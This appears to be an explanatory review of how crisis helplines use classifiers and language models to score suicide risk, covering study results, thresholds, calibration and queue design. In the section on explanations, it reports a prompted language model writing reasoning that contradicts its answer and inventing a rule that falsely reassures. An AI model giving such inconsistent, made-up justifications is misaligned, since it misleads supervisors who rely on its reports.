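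Removing the neighbouring messages cut accuracy from 0.86 to 0.62, because a message such as "ok" could belong to any stage. Using only half of the labelled messages cut it to 0.70. All these figures come from one supervisor's labels for 169 conversations, and they are reliable only if no conversation was split between the training and test data. Inputs for adjacent messages share two of their three messages, so splitting a conversation could put two thirds of a test example in the training data.

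Cahn didn't test a BERT-type model without the extra training on Shout's own text, so part of BERT's large advantage in predicting age may come from that training rather than from the design of the network.

### Asking a language model to fill in a risk scale

All of these methods need labels for training. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question about a transcript without further training. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 krisenchat transcripts using the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk.

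The scale has 16 yes/no items. Hopelessness, depression, suicide plans, recent losses and previous attempts count three points each, and the other 11, which include social withdrawal and substance abuse, count one point each. A total of up to 4 means low risk, 5 to 8 moderate, 9 to 11 high and 12 or more very high. If a texter's true score is in the high band, a single wrong answer on any three-point item always moves them into a different band.

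Four psychologists from krisenchat's suicide-prevention unit scored every transcript independently, and an item counted as present if at least three agreed. The researchers chose 25 transcripts from each risk band, all from girls and women aged 14 or over. This gave them enough severe cases to study, but a service normally sees a different mix. The scale also wasn't designed for young people, and one of its items is widowhood.

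Each transcript covered a texter's entire history with krisenchat, which could run to thousands of messages. For each question, the software split the history into chunks of 500 tokens and used a second model to find the five closest to the question in meaning. Only these went to the language model, Mixtral-8x7B, so it received at most about 2,500 tokens of the history at a time. An indirect remark, such as Leah's wish to disappear, might not resemble the question closely enough to be included. This limit comes from the set-up rather than from language models in general, since Mixtral can accept far more text and newer models even more.

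The researchers compared three types of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only the question from the scale's manual, a few-shot prompt added examples of positive and negative answers, and a chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason step by step before answering. They tested each prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, a setting that controls how random the output is. Repeating each combination 30 times produced 16 × 3 × 3 × 30 = 4,320 ratings per transcript. The score used the majority answer from each set of 30.

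A model can be consistent across repeated runs and still be wrong. At temperature 0, the zero-shot prompt gave perfectly consistent ratings for very high risk but missed nearly all of the texters in that band. The prompt's wording and examples are therefore part of the instrument, and a service that changes them needs to test the whole system again.

With a few hundred labels, a service can also fine-tune a language model. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights to produce the right one-word answer. Before training, a model specialised in Arabic answered "no" to the high-risk question for every test call, missing all 18 high-risk calls. After training on 237 calls, it found 12 of them. On English translations of the same calls, a different model found 11 before training and 16 after.

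The best fine-tuned language model also beat the best BERT-type model in both languages. An Arabic model with 8 billion weights did better than one with 70 billion at detecting milder suicidal thoughts, so size alone did not decide the results. The test was too small to rank the models reliably, but the gain from fine-tuning was much larger than most of the differences between the models.

### Data, cost, privacy and explanations

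The approaches make different demands on a service.

| | Labelled conversations | Computing | Explanation of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | About 2,100 for training at krisenchat | An ordinary computer | Influence of each word or phrase |
| Trained BERT-type classifier | About 1,000 for training at krisenchat, many more at Shout | A 4 GB graphics processor at krisenchat | Estimated influence of each word |
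| Prompted language model | None for training, but some for testing | A 24 GB graphics processor at krisenchat | Written reasoning, if requested |
| Fine-tuned language model | 237 for training in Lebanon | About 35 GB for the weights of the largest models alone, even when compressed | None with a one-word answer |

Prompting saves less expert work than it seems to, because a service still needs expert labels to check the answers. It also takes more computing. A trained classifier processes each conversation once, while a 16-item scale needs 16 prompts per conversation. Shout has about 2,000 conversations a day, so it would need about 32,000 prompts a day, or 960,000 if each is run 30 times.

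Prompting has one clear privacy advantage: the model doesn't train on texters' words, so it can't memorise them. The main danger is where the transcripts are sent. krisenchat didn't have to send them to a chatbot company because it used a model it could download and run itself, although on computers rented from Google. Word counts are the easiest to protect. Before the helpfulness study, krisenchat deleted every word that appeared in fewer than five chats, which removes many identifying details. This doesn't affect a word-count model that already ignores rare words, but it might harm a model that depends on whole sentences.

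Researchers usually explain a trained classifier's prediction by estimating how much each word contributed to it. Liu and colleagues used a method called LIME. Predictions from both of krisenchat's trained classifiers were explained with SHAP, which averages a word's effect over the different orders in which the words could be added. Suppose a message scores 0.1 without the words "always" and "alone", 0.2 with only "always", 0.3 with only "alone" and 0.7 with both. Adding "always" raises the score by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.25. The contribution of "alone", calculated the same way, is 0.35. Together they account for the full rise of 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7.

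The influential features in the suicidality classifier by Thomas and colleagues included references to oneself, negation, low self-esteem and absolute words. Inspecting such features can reveal a bad shortcut, such as a model relying on the volunteer's questions. But a supervisor can't tell from a list of words whether the texter is in danger, so somebody has to read the messages.

A language model's written reasoning is easier to follow and can be more misleading. In the krisenchat prompting study, the model wrote that a texter had confirmed a suicide plan, then answered that there was no explicit suicidal ideation. In another case, it wrote that intense suicidal thoughts didn't count as ideation without a plan or intent, a rule it had made up. A supervisor who read only the conclusion would have been falsely reassured. The software would be safer if it showed the messages behind each answer,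 so that the supervisor could check them against the transcript before reading the model's assessment.

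## Measuring risk prediction and setting the alert threshold

Leah told Tom that she had thoughts of suicide but no plan. A classifier that flags her for suicidal thoughts would be right under Shout's labels. At Lebanon's national helpline, a classifier for high risk would be right not to flag her, because that label requires a method, an intent or a plan. At Sahar, the classifier has to distinguish people in imminent danger from cases like hers, which are ordinary there. A classifier's score at one service is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do at another.

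### The results so far

The table below gives the main results, newest first. The Lebanese figures come from *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Sahar's from Levi-Belz and colleagues, SafeUT's from Broadbent and colleagues, and Shout's from Cahn. krisenchat has two rows, one for the language model that Thomas and colleagues prompted and one for the classifier they trained. A dash means the main results don't include the figure.

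| Service and date | Cases to find | Compared with | Cases in the test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, September 2026 | Method, intent or plan | None of these | 18 of 60 (30%) | 89% | 86% | 73% | 0.93 |
| Sahar, December 2025 | Imminent risk | Other suicide risk | Not stated (9.4% of all chats) | 49% | – | 47% | 0.69 |
| krisenchat language model, November 2025 | Very high risk | All lower bands | 25 of 100 (25%) | 31% | 92% | – | – |
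| krisenchat classifier, 2025 | Method, intent or attempt | Milder thoughts or none | 140 of 420 (33%) | 72% | About 84% | 69% | 0.87 |
| SafeUT, 2023 | Moderate risk or above | Low risk | About 88 of 599 (15%) | 62% | 93% | 60% | 0.90 |
| Shout, 2020 | A ticked rung of the risk ladder | Rung not ticked | About 33% for thoughts, 14% for means | – | – | – | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The Lebanese row gives results for the best model on English translations of the calls. The best model on the original Arabic found four fewer high-risk calls but raised three false alarms rather than six. With so few calls, these differences could easily be due to chance.

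Cahn's AUC rises with each rung, from 0.955 for thoughts to 0.978 for a plan, 0.981 for means and 0.985 for a timeframe. Cahn also reports F1, which combines sensitivity and precision:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision ÷ (sensitivity + precision)

F1 is about 0.83 for suicidal thoughts but only 0.77 for a timeframe. The base rate affects F1 but not AUC, so the two can move in opposite directions. If the timeframe model makes as many false alarms as misses, an F1 of 0.77 means it finds 77% of the texters with a timeframe and 23% of its flags are wrong, which can't be inferred from its AUC of 0.985.

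### Why the scores can't be ranked

Sahar's AUC of 0.69 is low compared with the others, but its task was the hardest. The model had to distinguish imminent risk from other suicide risk, while most of the other models distinguished risk from little or no risk.

krisenchat's classifier did both jobs, so its results show how much the comparison group matters. It had an AUC of 0.96 for recognising chats with no suicidality, and it mistook only about 1% of suicidal chats for safe ones. Its AUC was 0.85 for picking out chats with milder suicidal thoughts and 0.87 for those with a method, an intent or an attempt, because it often confused the two.

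The krisenchat language model shows the same pattern. When the prompt included examples, the model rated 92% of texters in the three upper risk bands above low risk, but it put only 31% of those at very high risk in the right band. It probably rated some of the very-high-risk texters it misplaced as "high", and a supervisor who receives alerts for both bands would still have seen them. The prompt without examples was much more dangerous because it led the model to rate about half of the texters in the three upper bands as low risk.

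Severe risk can be easier to detect than milder risk. In Lebanon, the best models did better on high-risk calls (AUC 0.93) than on a milder label for a wish to be dead or general suicidal thoughts (0.87). The researchers suggest that people talk about a method or plan directly, while milder thoughts sound much like ordinary distress.

Sahar's method was also weaker. It counted phrases from 38 categories, such as loneliness or tolerance of pain, and fed the counts into a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The published figures don't show how much of the low AUC is due to the method and how much to the difficulty of the task. Running a BERT-type model on the same chats would show this.

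Researchers can also make a task easier by leaving out the difficult cases. In *Text Psychometrics*, a study of Crisis Text Line, the test data contained 206 conversations that led to an emergency intervention and 2,152 in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe. The test left out texters who have a plan but agree to stay safe. A working service hears from these texters too, and they are the ones a model is most likely to confuse with emergencies, so a model will probably score lower in everyday use than on this test.

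### Small tests and flattering averages

The 89% sensitivity in the Lebanese study has a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 97%. It comes from the best of five language models that the researchers trained on the English calls. The other four found between 50% and 78% of the high-risk calls. When researchers choose a model by its score on the test data, part of that score is luck, so the model would probably score lower on new calls.

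krisenchat's classifier has a similar problem. The researchers stopped its training when accuracy on the test data stopped improving, so the test data helped to shape the model. They also copied examples from the rarer categories until the test set had grown from 337 sessions to 420. Copies add no information, and they raise precision by making cases look more common than they were.

SafeUT's test was cleaner because the researchers used one tenth of the conversations to choose between versions of the model and a separate tenth to test it. Both tenths had the same mix of risk levels as the full dataset. They report that sensitivity varied by only about half a percentage point when they retrained the model five times, but this doesn't measure the uncertainty from which conversations happened to be in the test set. With about 88 higher-risk conversations in that set, the 95% confidence interval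 for a sensitivity of 62% runs from roughly 52% to 72%.

An average score can hide a useless model. The Lebanese study reports macro-F1, the mean of the F1 for cases and the F1 for non-cases. One model output "no" for every high-risk question. Since 70% of the calls were not high risk, its F1 was 0.82 for non-cases and 0 for cases, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41. Another model output "yes" for every question about milder risk and had a macro-F1 of 0.34. Neither score shows whether the model flags nobody or everybody. Readers therefore need the four counts: cases found, cases missed, false alarms and correct non-flags.

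### Checking Sahar's precision

A precision of 47% would be a good result for imminent risk if Sahar's volunteers could expect it in daily work. Levi-Belz and colleagues repeated the imminent-risk chats during training to give the model enough examples. This is common practice and doesn't distort the test results if the test data keep the natural proportion of such chats. They don't report what share of the test chats were imminent-risk.

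We can check the published figures against each other by supposing that the model scored all 3,309 chats, with imminent chats at their natural rate. With a sensitivity of 49.2%, it would have found about 154 of the 312 imminent chats. A precision of 46.7% implies about 175 false alarms among the other 2,997, which is a false-alarm rate of 5.8% and a specificity of 94%.

A model with that sensitivity and specificity should normally have an AUC of at least

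(1 + 0.492 − 0.058) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.72

which is higher than the reported 0.69. The rule assumes that the trade-off between misses and false alarms follows the usual smooth curve, so the mismatch isn't proof of an error. But the numbers would fit better if at least 17% of the test chats had been imminent, nearly twice the natural share. If the AUC and the sensitivity are both right, precision at the natural rate would be no more than about 31%. Sahar should plan for two false alarms or more per correct alert until somebody publishes the counts.

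### What SafeUT's figures mean for 1,000 conversations

SafeUT's test data had the natural mix of higher-risk and lower-risk conversations, so its percentages can be used directly to estimate workload. Of 1,000 conversations, 147 are higher risk. The model flags 91 of them and misses 56. It also flags 61 of the 853 lower-risk conversations. A supervisor would therefore have 152 flagged conversations to open, of which 60% are higher risk.

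But most of those 147 texters are at moderate risk. The conversations that matter most are the roughly 2% that end in an emergency referral, about 19 or 20 in 1,000. If a model designed to detect only these had the same sensitivity and specificity, a much smaller share of its alerts would be correct.

| In 1,000 conversations | Moderate risk or above | Emergency referral |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 147 | 19 to 20 |
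| Found | 91 | About 12 |
| Missed | 56 | About 7 |
| False alarms | 61 | About 70 |
| Precision | 60% | About 15% |

The model is just as good in both columns, but the lower base rate cuts precision by three quarters. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

When cases are rare, specificity matters most in this formula. For half of the emergency alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of 98.7%, so it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 80 of the other texters. The Lebanese model has the highest sensitivity in the table, but at a base rate of 2% its precision would drop from 73% to about 11%, and the precision of krisenchat's classifier would drop from 69% to about 8%.

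The emergency column describes a hypothetical model that flags only emergencies. SafeUT's actual model also flags moderate risk, so a supervisor looking for emergencies would still have to open all 152 flagged conversations. If the model found 12 emergencies, they would make up 8% of its alerts, and even if it found them all, only 13%. It may well find more than 62% of emergencies, since people in immediate danger often say so plainly. The test can't show this reliably because it includes only about 12 emergency referrals, a tenth of SafeUT's 117.

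Some apparent false alarms may also be correct. When reviewers re-read SafeUT's false alarms, they judged a substantial share to be higher risk than first labeled. This affects the first column much more than the second, since a reviewer is unlikely to find 70 overlooked emergencies in 1,000 conversations.

### How moving the threshold changes the errors

Broadbent and colleagues compared their neural network with a word-count model. The network's AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.90 against 0.88. Its sensitivity was much higher (62% against 40%), which they present as an advantage, but its specificity was lower (93% against 98%). The word-count model was in effect using a stricter threshold, and would have found more cases with a lower one.

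The next table gives estimates of what the network would do at other thresholds. Only the second row uses published figures. The other rows are based on the assumption that the model's scores for higher-risk and lower-risk conversations form two bell curves of equal width. This simple assumption nearly reproduces SafeUT's AUC.

| Threshold | Found of 147 | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra case found |
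|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 57 | 90 | 17 | 77% | – |
| As published | 91 | 56 | 61 | 60% | 1.3 |
| Lower | 113 | 34 | 128 | 47% | 3 |
| Much lower | 131 | 16 | 256 | 34% | 7 |
| Very low | 141 | 6 | 427 | 25% | 17 |

In the strict row, the network finds 57 cases with 17 false alarms. The word-count model's published rates give 58 cases with 18 false alarms. If the estimate is right, the two models are about equally good at that point, and most of the difference in sensitivity came from where each threshold was set.

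The last column is useful for a manager because it shows how many false alarms come with each additional case found. The first cases are easy to find because they stand out. As the threshold drops, the model flags conversations that look more like everyone else's, and the number of false alarms per additional case rises from about one to 17. Only flagging everyone guarantees that the model misses nobody.

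### Choosing a threshold

Staff time is one limit on how low the alert threshold can be set. If Shout's roughly 2,000 daily conversations resembled SafeUT's, the published threshold would flag about 304 of them. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 51 hours a day, or more than six people working eight-hour days. The "much lower" threshold would require about 16 people.

Suppose Shout's reviewers can read only 100 conversations a day. The simplest rule is to rank the day's finished conversations by score and read the top 100. Those 100 are 5% of the day's total, and about 15% of the total are true cases, so reviewers would find at most a third of the cases even if all 100 were true cases. A service that promises to catch most missed risk has to hire more reviewers or look for a rarer kind of case.

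The other consideration is how bad each error is. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation is a true case, *M* the harm of missing one and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected harm of staying silent is greater:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which gives *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag every conversation with at least a 10% chance of being a case. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

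For their trained classifier, Thomas and colleagues considered thresholds between 15% and 30% for texters who had mentioned a method, an intent or an attempt. These thresholds imply that missing such a texter is between 2.3 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems far too low if a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a supervisor's time, but it might be reasonable if an alert led straight to a police visit. The researchers say they chose the range partly from how common such cases were in their sample, but the share of cases shouldn't affect how bad it is to miss one.

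They then used decision curve analysis, which expresses both kinds of error in one number called net benefit. For *n* conversations and a threshold *t*:

net benefit = (cases found ÷ *n*) − (false alarms ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The second part subtracts a penalty for each false alarm, and the threshold sets the size of that penalty. A net benefit of 0.20 is equivalent to finding 20 true cases in 100 conversations with no false alarms. krisenchat's classifier reached 0.20 to 0.25 and did better than flagging everybody or nobody. Like precision, though, net benefit depends on the base rate. A third of the sessions in the enlarged test set were cases. If only 2% had been, even a perfect classifier could not have scored above 0.02. A service should therefore use its own mix of conversations to test whether a classifier does better than flagging everybody or nobody.

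A service can tolerate many false alarms when it uses a risk score to choose finished conversations for a coach to read. An alert during a conversation interrupts a volunteer, so it may need a stricter threshold. The service can use the same score for both purposes by setting two thresholds.

The Lebanese researchers recommend telling helpline staff before launch how many extra reviews to expect each week. This is sound advice, because supervisors who get more alerts than they expected will ignore some of them, which in effect changes the threshold. Supervisors, volunteers and former texters should help choose the threshold, because Shout's coaches and volunteers already disagreed about which error is worse, and maximising an accuracy score can't settle that.

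### Predicting what someone will do later

The classifiers in the first table detect risk that a texter has expressed and a helpline worker or expert has recognised, but none of them predicts suicide. Detection is easier because the evidence is usually in the conversation, and the person who assigned the label had access to the same words. A later attempt also depends on events after the conversation, such as a break-up or a lost job, and on whether the help works.

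Research on that harder task mostly uses medical records and questionnaires. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of models has grown substantially, but researchers still debate whether these models can improve risk assessment.

Models predict self-injury without intent to die fairly well. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, combined 12 studies with 33,366 participants and found an AUC of 0.83 for ensemble models, which pool the predictions of several simpler models. Self-injury is far more common than suicide, particularly among adolescents, so a larger share of alerts is correct at the same AUC.

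High scores in this field are easy to misread. *Suicide Risk Screening in Jails*, the protocol for a pilot study, cites accuracy estimates from the high 0.80s to the low 0.90s for suicide attempts and deaths and takes them to mean that predictions are right nearly 90% of the time. If 1 person in 1,000 will die by suicide within the prediction period, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that screens 100,000 people will flag 90 of the 100 who will die, along with 9,990 who won't. Its predictions are right 90% of the time, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags will die by suicide in that period.

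Texters to a crisis line are at higher risk than the general population, so the same calculation would give a less extreme result for them. The small Beijing hotline study justifies further research, but nearly half of its callers later attempted suicide, so an ordinary service can't expect the same precision.

Levi-Belz and colleagues describe Sahar's AUC as broadly in line with earlier research on predicting suicide, where accuracy is usually modest. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because Sahar's label records a decision that the volunteer and supervisor made during the same chat, and such a decision should be easier to predict than an attempt weeks later.

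A service should therefore word its alerts as claims that a supervisor can check in the transcript, such as "This texter may have mentioned a plan." None of these studies supports an alert such as "This texter has an 80% risk of suicide."

### Checks to demand before using a score

The rule for choosing a threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the conversations with a score of 0.3 are true cases. A model can rank conversations well and still be poorly calibrated. krisenchat's classifier underestimated the probability that a chat was suicidal when the score was above 0.5 and overestimated it when the score was below 0.5. A chat with a score of 0.7 therefore had a more than 70% chance of being suicidal. The researchers recommend correcting this before any clinical use.

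Training on an artificial mix of cases also disturbs calibration. In *Text Psychometrics*, half of the training conversations were emergencies, compared with 9% of the test conversations. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for the training mix, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real chance of about 9% in the test data, and 0.9 to about 46%. A service that knows its base rate can correct for this by converting the score to odds, multiplying by the real odds of a case and dividing by the odds in the training data.

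The Brier score, a common summary of calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. krisenchat's classifier scored 0.10 and a simpler model scored 0.18. For rare cases, this measure is as misleading as plain accuracy. If 2% of texters need an emergency referral, a model that predicts a 2% risk for everyone gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.02 but is useless for identifying who needs one. A plot of predicted against actual risk is less misleading.

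There is little evidence on different groups of texters. Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic data and warn that their results may not hold for other populations. Both of krisenchat's samples were mostly or entirely female. Sahar already records visitors' age range and gender, so it could report misses and false alarms for each group.

Comparing sensitivity between groups takes more data than most services expect. To measure a sensitivity of around 62% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 90 true cases in each group. At SafeUT's base rate, that means about 600 conversations per group, about as many as its entire test set contains. For emergency referrals, each group would need more than 4,500 conversations. A small service may have to collect cases for several years or pool them with other services.

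Risk prediction needs to be tested separately in each language. Sahar answers chats in Hebrew and Arabic, but according to the Lebanese study, the published analysis of them used only the Hebrew ones. In Lebanon, translating the calls into English didn't reduce the best scores, which is encouraging for services with few labelled conversations. But that result comes from one dialect and one translation system, and the calls had already been transcribed by automatic speech recognition.

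Spelling and slang matter too, especially for young texters. When krisenchat's researchers examined an invented chat, the classifier gave little weight to a misspelled German phrase for a break-up. They interpret this in one part of their paper as a sign that the model handles typing errors well, and in another as a sign that it doesn't fully understand them. A direct test would be to misspell the important words in real conversations and see whether the scores change.

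Researchers should also test a model on conversations from later months than its training data. A random split puts conversations from the same week in both the training and the test data, so it doesn't measure how well the model handles new slang, a new crisis or a change in the volunteers' script. All of a texter's conversations should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the model can score well by recognising texters from the training data. The Lebanese researchers split their data by call, so a repeat caller could appear on both sides.

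Every result in the first table comes from the service that supplied the training data, and the lack of testing elsewhere is the largest gap. A model trained at Shout has learned from conversations in which volunteers ask four questions in a fixed order, and it may do much worse where counsellors ask different ones. A second service should first test the model unchanged, with its original threshold, then recalibrate it and test it again on fresh conversations.

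The final check should use every conversation as it arrives, including the short and very long ones that Cahn and others left out. The Lebanese calls, for example, all lasted between five and ten minutes. Running the model for a few weeks without acting on its scores would let the service measure its real base rate and number of alerts. Experts would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many people the model missed.

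## Using risk scores while a conversation is running

Almost every accuracy figure so far comes from finished conversations. To help Leah while she is still texting, a supervisor needs a score based only on what she and Tom have written up to that moment. Cahn did not measure the accuracy of such a score.

### Why the finished-conversation model isn't enough

Cahn's main model relies on later messages as well as earlier ones. By the end, Leah's transcript contains Tom's ladder questions, her answers and her plan to ring her sister. A more serious conversation may also include a supervisor taking over or a mention of an ambulance. The model can often get the label right from these late messages, which aren't available five minutes into a conversation.

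Software could still run the model on half a conversation, but the published accuracy wouldn't apply. Cahn dropped conversations under 1,200 characters from the data, so the model never trained on anything as short as an opening exchange. The software would also have to process the whole text again after every message. For a conversation of 40 messages, that means processing 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages instead of 40.

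Cahn therefore proposed using GPT-2, an early relative of the models behind ChatGPT, for live predictions. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can produce a score after any message and reuse its earlier calculations. Cahn trained it to predict the next word in Shout's conversations, but did not train it to predict risk.

The plan was for the full model to process a finished conversation and produce a probability for each label, and for GPT-2 to learn to give the same probabilities after every message of that conversation. This supplies a training target even where the texter left the survey blank, and the target reflects how confident the full model was. Where a real label exists, Cahn suggested averaging it with the full model's prediction to stop errors from building up.

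One consequence is that early scores will usually be low, even for texters who turn out to be in danger. Suppose 100 conversations begin exactly like Leah's, and the full model eventually scores 12 of them at 0.9 and the other 88 at 0.05. GPT-2 can't yet tell them apart, so its best output is the average:

0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.05 ≈ 0.15

That is a reasonable estimate, but an alert threshold of 0.5 would miss all 12. A live model therefore needs its own thresholds, probably lower ones early in the conversation. It would also copy the full model's mistakes, including any tendency to treat unasked questions as a sign of safety.

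Cahn didn't build this model, and Ralton still described live flagging as a future aim when the journal version appeared in 2024.

### How early the signs appear

Broadbent and colleagues ran their SafeUT classifier on unfinished conversations. They plotted its score after each message for one correct flag, one false alarm and one miss, and published fictionalised versions of the three conversations. In the correct flag, the score jumped when the texter said they wanted to kill themselves. In the false alarm, it rose when the texter confirmed suicidal intent, so the counsellor may have rated the risk too low. In the miss, it was high while the texter was distressed and fell as the conversation turned casual.

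The scores changed at sensible moments, but three examples can't show whether alerts would come early enough to be useful. In the correct flag, the counsellor received the decisive message at the same moment as the software, so an alert would have given no earlier warning. An alert might still have helped if the counsellor had been busy with another texter, or if a supervisor had been watching many conversations at once.

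The score also rose when a distressed texter stopped replying, presumably because the counsellor's follow-up messages went unanswered. Silence is weak evidence of risk, since texters had stopped replying in 14 of SafeUT's 33 false alarms and 11 of its 32 misses. At Shout, where some texters fall asleep or lose their connection, these rises could set off many unnecessary alerts.

Levi-Belz and colleagues fitted separate models to the text available after different shares of each of the 3,309 Sahar chats. An odds ratio above 1 means that more language of a given kind goes with higher odds of imminent risk. A quarter of the way through, or about nine minutes into an average 37-minute chat, language about a specific plan and intent already had an odds ratio of 1.56, compared with 1.77 for the whole chat. Self-harm became a useful sign only around the middle. Rigid thinking was a stronger sign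 in the middle and later stages, while a feeling of being trapped predicted imminent risk for most of the chat but not at the end.

This suggests that explicit signs of danger often appear early and subtler ones later. Scoring only the beginning of a conversation, a shortcut Cahn took because GPT-2 can't process long texts, could therefore miss the subtler signs. Newer language models accept far more text, so a service no longer needs this shortcut.

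But Sahar's analysis isn't a test of a live system either, because nine minutes into a chat, nobody knows whether it is a quarter or half over. If emergencies also lead to longer chats, the first quarter of an emergency chat would contain more text and so more phrases to count, making early detection look easier than it is. The article doesn't give the model's accuracy at each point. A better test would score every chat after a fixed number of messages and stop before the volunteer contacts a supervisor.

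A risk score meant to prompt a volunteer to ask about suicide is needed early in the conversation. Nancy Lublin, then chief executive of Crisis Text Line, told Tri States Public Radio (2020) that the best time to ask was between the 8th and 20th message. SafeUT's conversations average about 46 messages, so in a conversation of that length the prompt would have to appear within roughly the first 40%.

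### What services use now

In published accounts of these services, the only use of a risk score while a texter is waiting or talking is to order the queue.

| Service | What the software does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Orders the queue using opening messages | In use |
| Shout | Orders the queue using first messages | In use |
| The Trevor Project | Orders the queue using an intake form | In use in 2020, current use unclear |
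| ProtoCall, which answers some 988 calls | Reviews recordings after the call | Funded trial |
| Kids Help Phone, Canada | Labels the issues discussed in a conversation | Model published, extent of live use unclear |
| Shout, SafeUT and Sahar | Alerts staff to risk during a conversation | Proposed by researchers |

Crisis Text Line has the longest record of using risk scores during conversations. When it launched in 2013, its software moved texters to the top of the queue if their opening messages contained any of 50 words that staff had chosen largely by instinct. The word list flagged people who wrote that they weren't suicidal and missed people who described danger in other words. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, a model trained on words and phrases from past conversations cut false alarms by 52% and misses by 13% in a test on more than 45,000 new conversations.

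By December 2017 the service had moved to neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the networks identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the service could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. It also describes a plan to update the score during the conversation, which was expected to detect risk 5 to 10 minutes sooner than a human could. The service's privacy policy of July 2025 mentions automated processing only for deciding the order in which texters reach a volunteer.

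The 86% is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because software that flagged everyone would find 100%. Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* gives the same figure but cites 200 million messages instead of 65 million, so either the extra data made no difference or nobody updated the figure. The labels may also depend on the predictions. The original system highlighted flagged conversations in orange, and a volunteer who expects danger may be more likely to ask about it and record it. If later versions also showed the flag, some of the agreement between the model and volunteers may have come from the flag.

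Shout uses Crisis Text Line's technology to order its queue. Mental Health Innovations says it uses AI for a training simulator, feedback analysis and the tool for spotting robotic volunteers, but does not mention live risk alerts.

The Trevor Project, a US charity for LGBTQ young people, has published the most useful account of how to design a queue. *How The Trevor Project assesses LGBTQ youth suicide risk with TensorFlow* (Lee, Fichter and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that places each person in a priority or standard queue based on their answers to four intake questions, including a free-text one. The team chose the threshold for the priority queue by simulating how long high-risk young people would wait, given the number of counsellors and the flow of new contacts. This is better than choosing the threshold with the best accuracy score, because the queue is meant to shorten those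 waits.

They also compared error rates across more than 20 demographic groups and made sure the model didn't favour or disfavour any group more often than the previous system had. This keeps inequalities from getting worse but allows existing ones to continue. The intake form was also a limitation, since young people who gave very similar answers on it sometimes received opposite ratings after a full conversation.

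The US national crisis line, 988, is a network of more than 200 independent centres, according to the congressional watchdog GAO, so no single answer about live risk scoring covers all of it. In one documented project with ProtoCall, the software company Lyssn received a $2.1 million federal grant to monitor the quality of risk assessments, according to GovTech's *Suicide Risk Assessment for 988 Receives Boost from Grant*. WRTV reports that the software would assess recordings afterwards and wouldn't affect the call. The Canadian model described in Vector Institute's *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025) identifies topics to support frontline staff, which is a different task from scoring risk.

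Some services don't want to use risk scores at all. Neville (2025) reports in *When Help Isn't Fully Human* that Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by trans people, says machine learning doesn't shape its support.

### When the queue is wrong

Ordering the queue by risk helps only when people are waiting. When Shout is quiet, it might save a texter a few seconds. boyd describes it as Crisis Text Line's response to spikes in demand, when there aren't enough counsellors.

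At a busy time, a high-risk texter whom the software misses can wait longer than they would without it. Suppose 20 people are waiting in random order and a volunteer becomes free every minute. Each person waits 10.5 minutes on average. If the software flags six people and moves them to the front, they wait 3.5 minutes on average and the other 14 wait 13.5. On average, a high-risk texter therefore waits seven minutes less if the software flags them and three minutes longer if it doesn't.

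With a sensitivity of 86%, the average wait for high-risk texters would be 0.86 × 3.5 + 0.14 × 13.5 = 4.9 minutes, less than half of what it was. But the 14% the software misses would wait 13.5 minutes, which is longer than before. In a real queue they can wait even longer, because new texters keep arriving and each one the software flags goes ahead of them.

A service can limit this harm by moving anyone who has waited more than, say, ten minutes to the front of the queue, regardless of their score. It should also review past conversations that ended in an emergency intervention and check how long the unflagged texters had waited. Shout can do both without a new model.

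False alarms matter here too, because every flagged texter who isn't in danger delays the others. If the software flagged 15 of the 20 people, those 15 would wait eight minutes on average, and most of the benefit would be lost.

### When an alert is wrong

If software wrongly prompts Tom to ask about suicide, Leah gets a question she may find intrusive, which is probably a small harm. Early in 2019 Crisis Text Line began asking every texter about suicide, and Lublin told Tri States Public Radio that satisfaction rose from 85% to 87% by the end of that year. The policy may not have caused the rise, since the service may have changed in other ways that year and the figure covers only people who gave feedback. But a large drop in satisfaction would probably have shown up.

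If asking about suicide has so little downside, a service may not need a classifier to decide whom to ask. Having volunteers ask every texter is simpler and covers those who only hint at suicide. An alert would then be more useful for catching conversations where the volunteer forgot to ask or accepted a vague answer.

False alarms to supervisors are a bigger problem. A model built to detect only emergencies might raise 70 false alarms per 1,000 conversations (estimated in the previous section), or about 140 a day at Shout's volume. Reading each for five minutes would take supervisors almost 12 hours a day in total, and they would watch other conversations less closely during that time.

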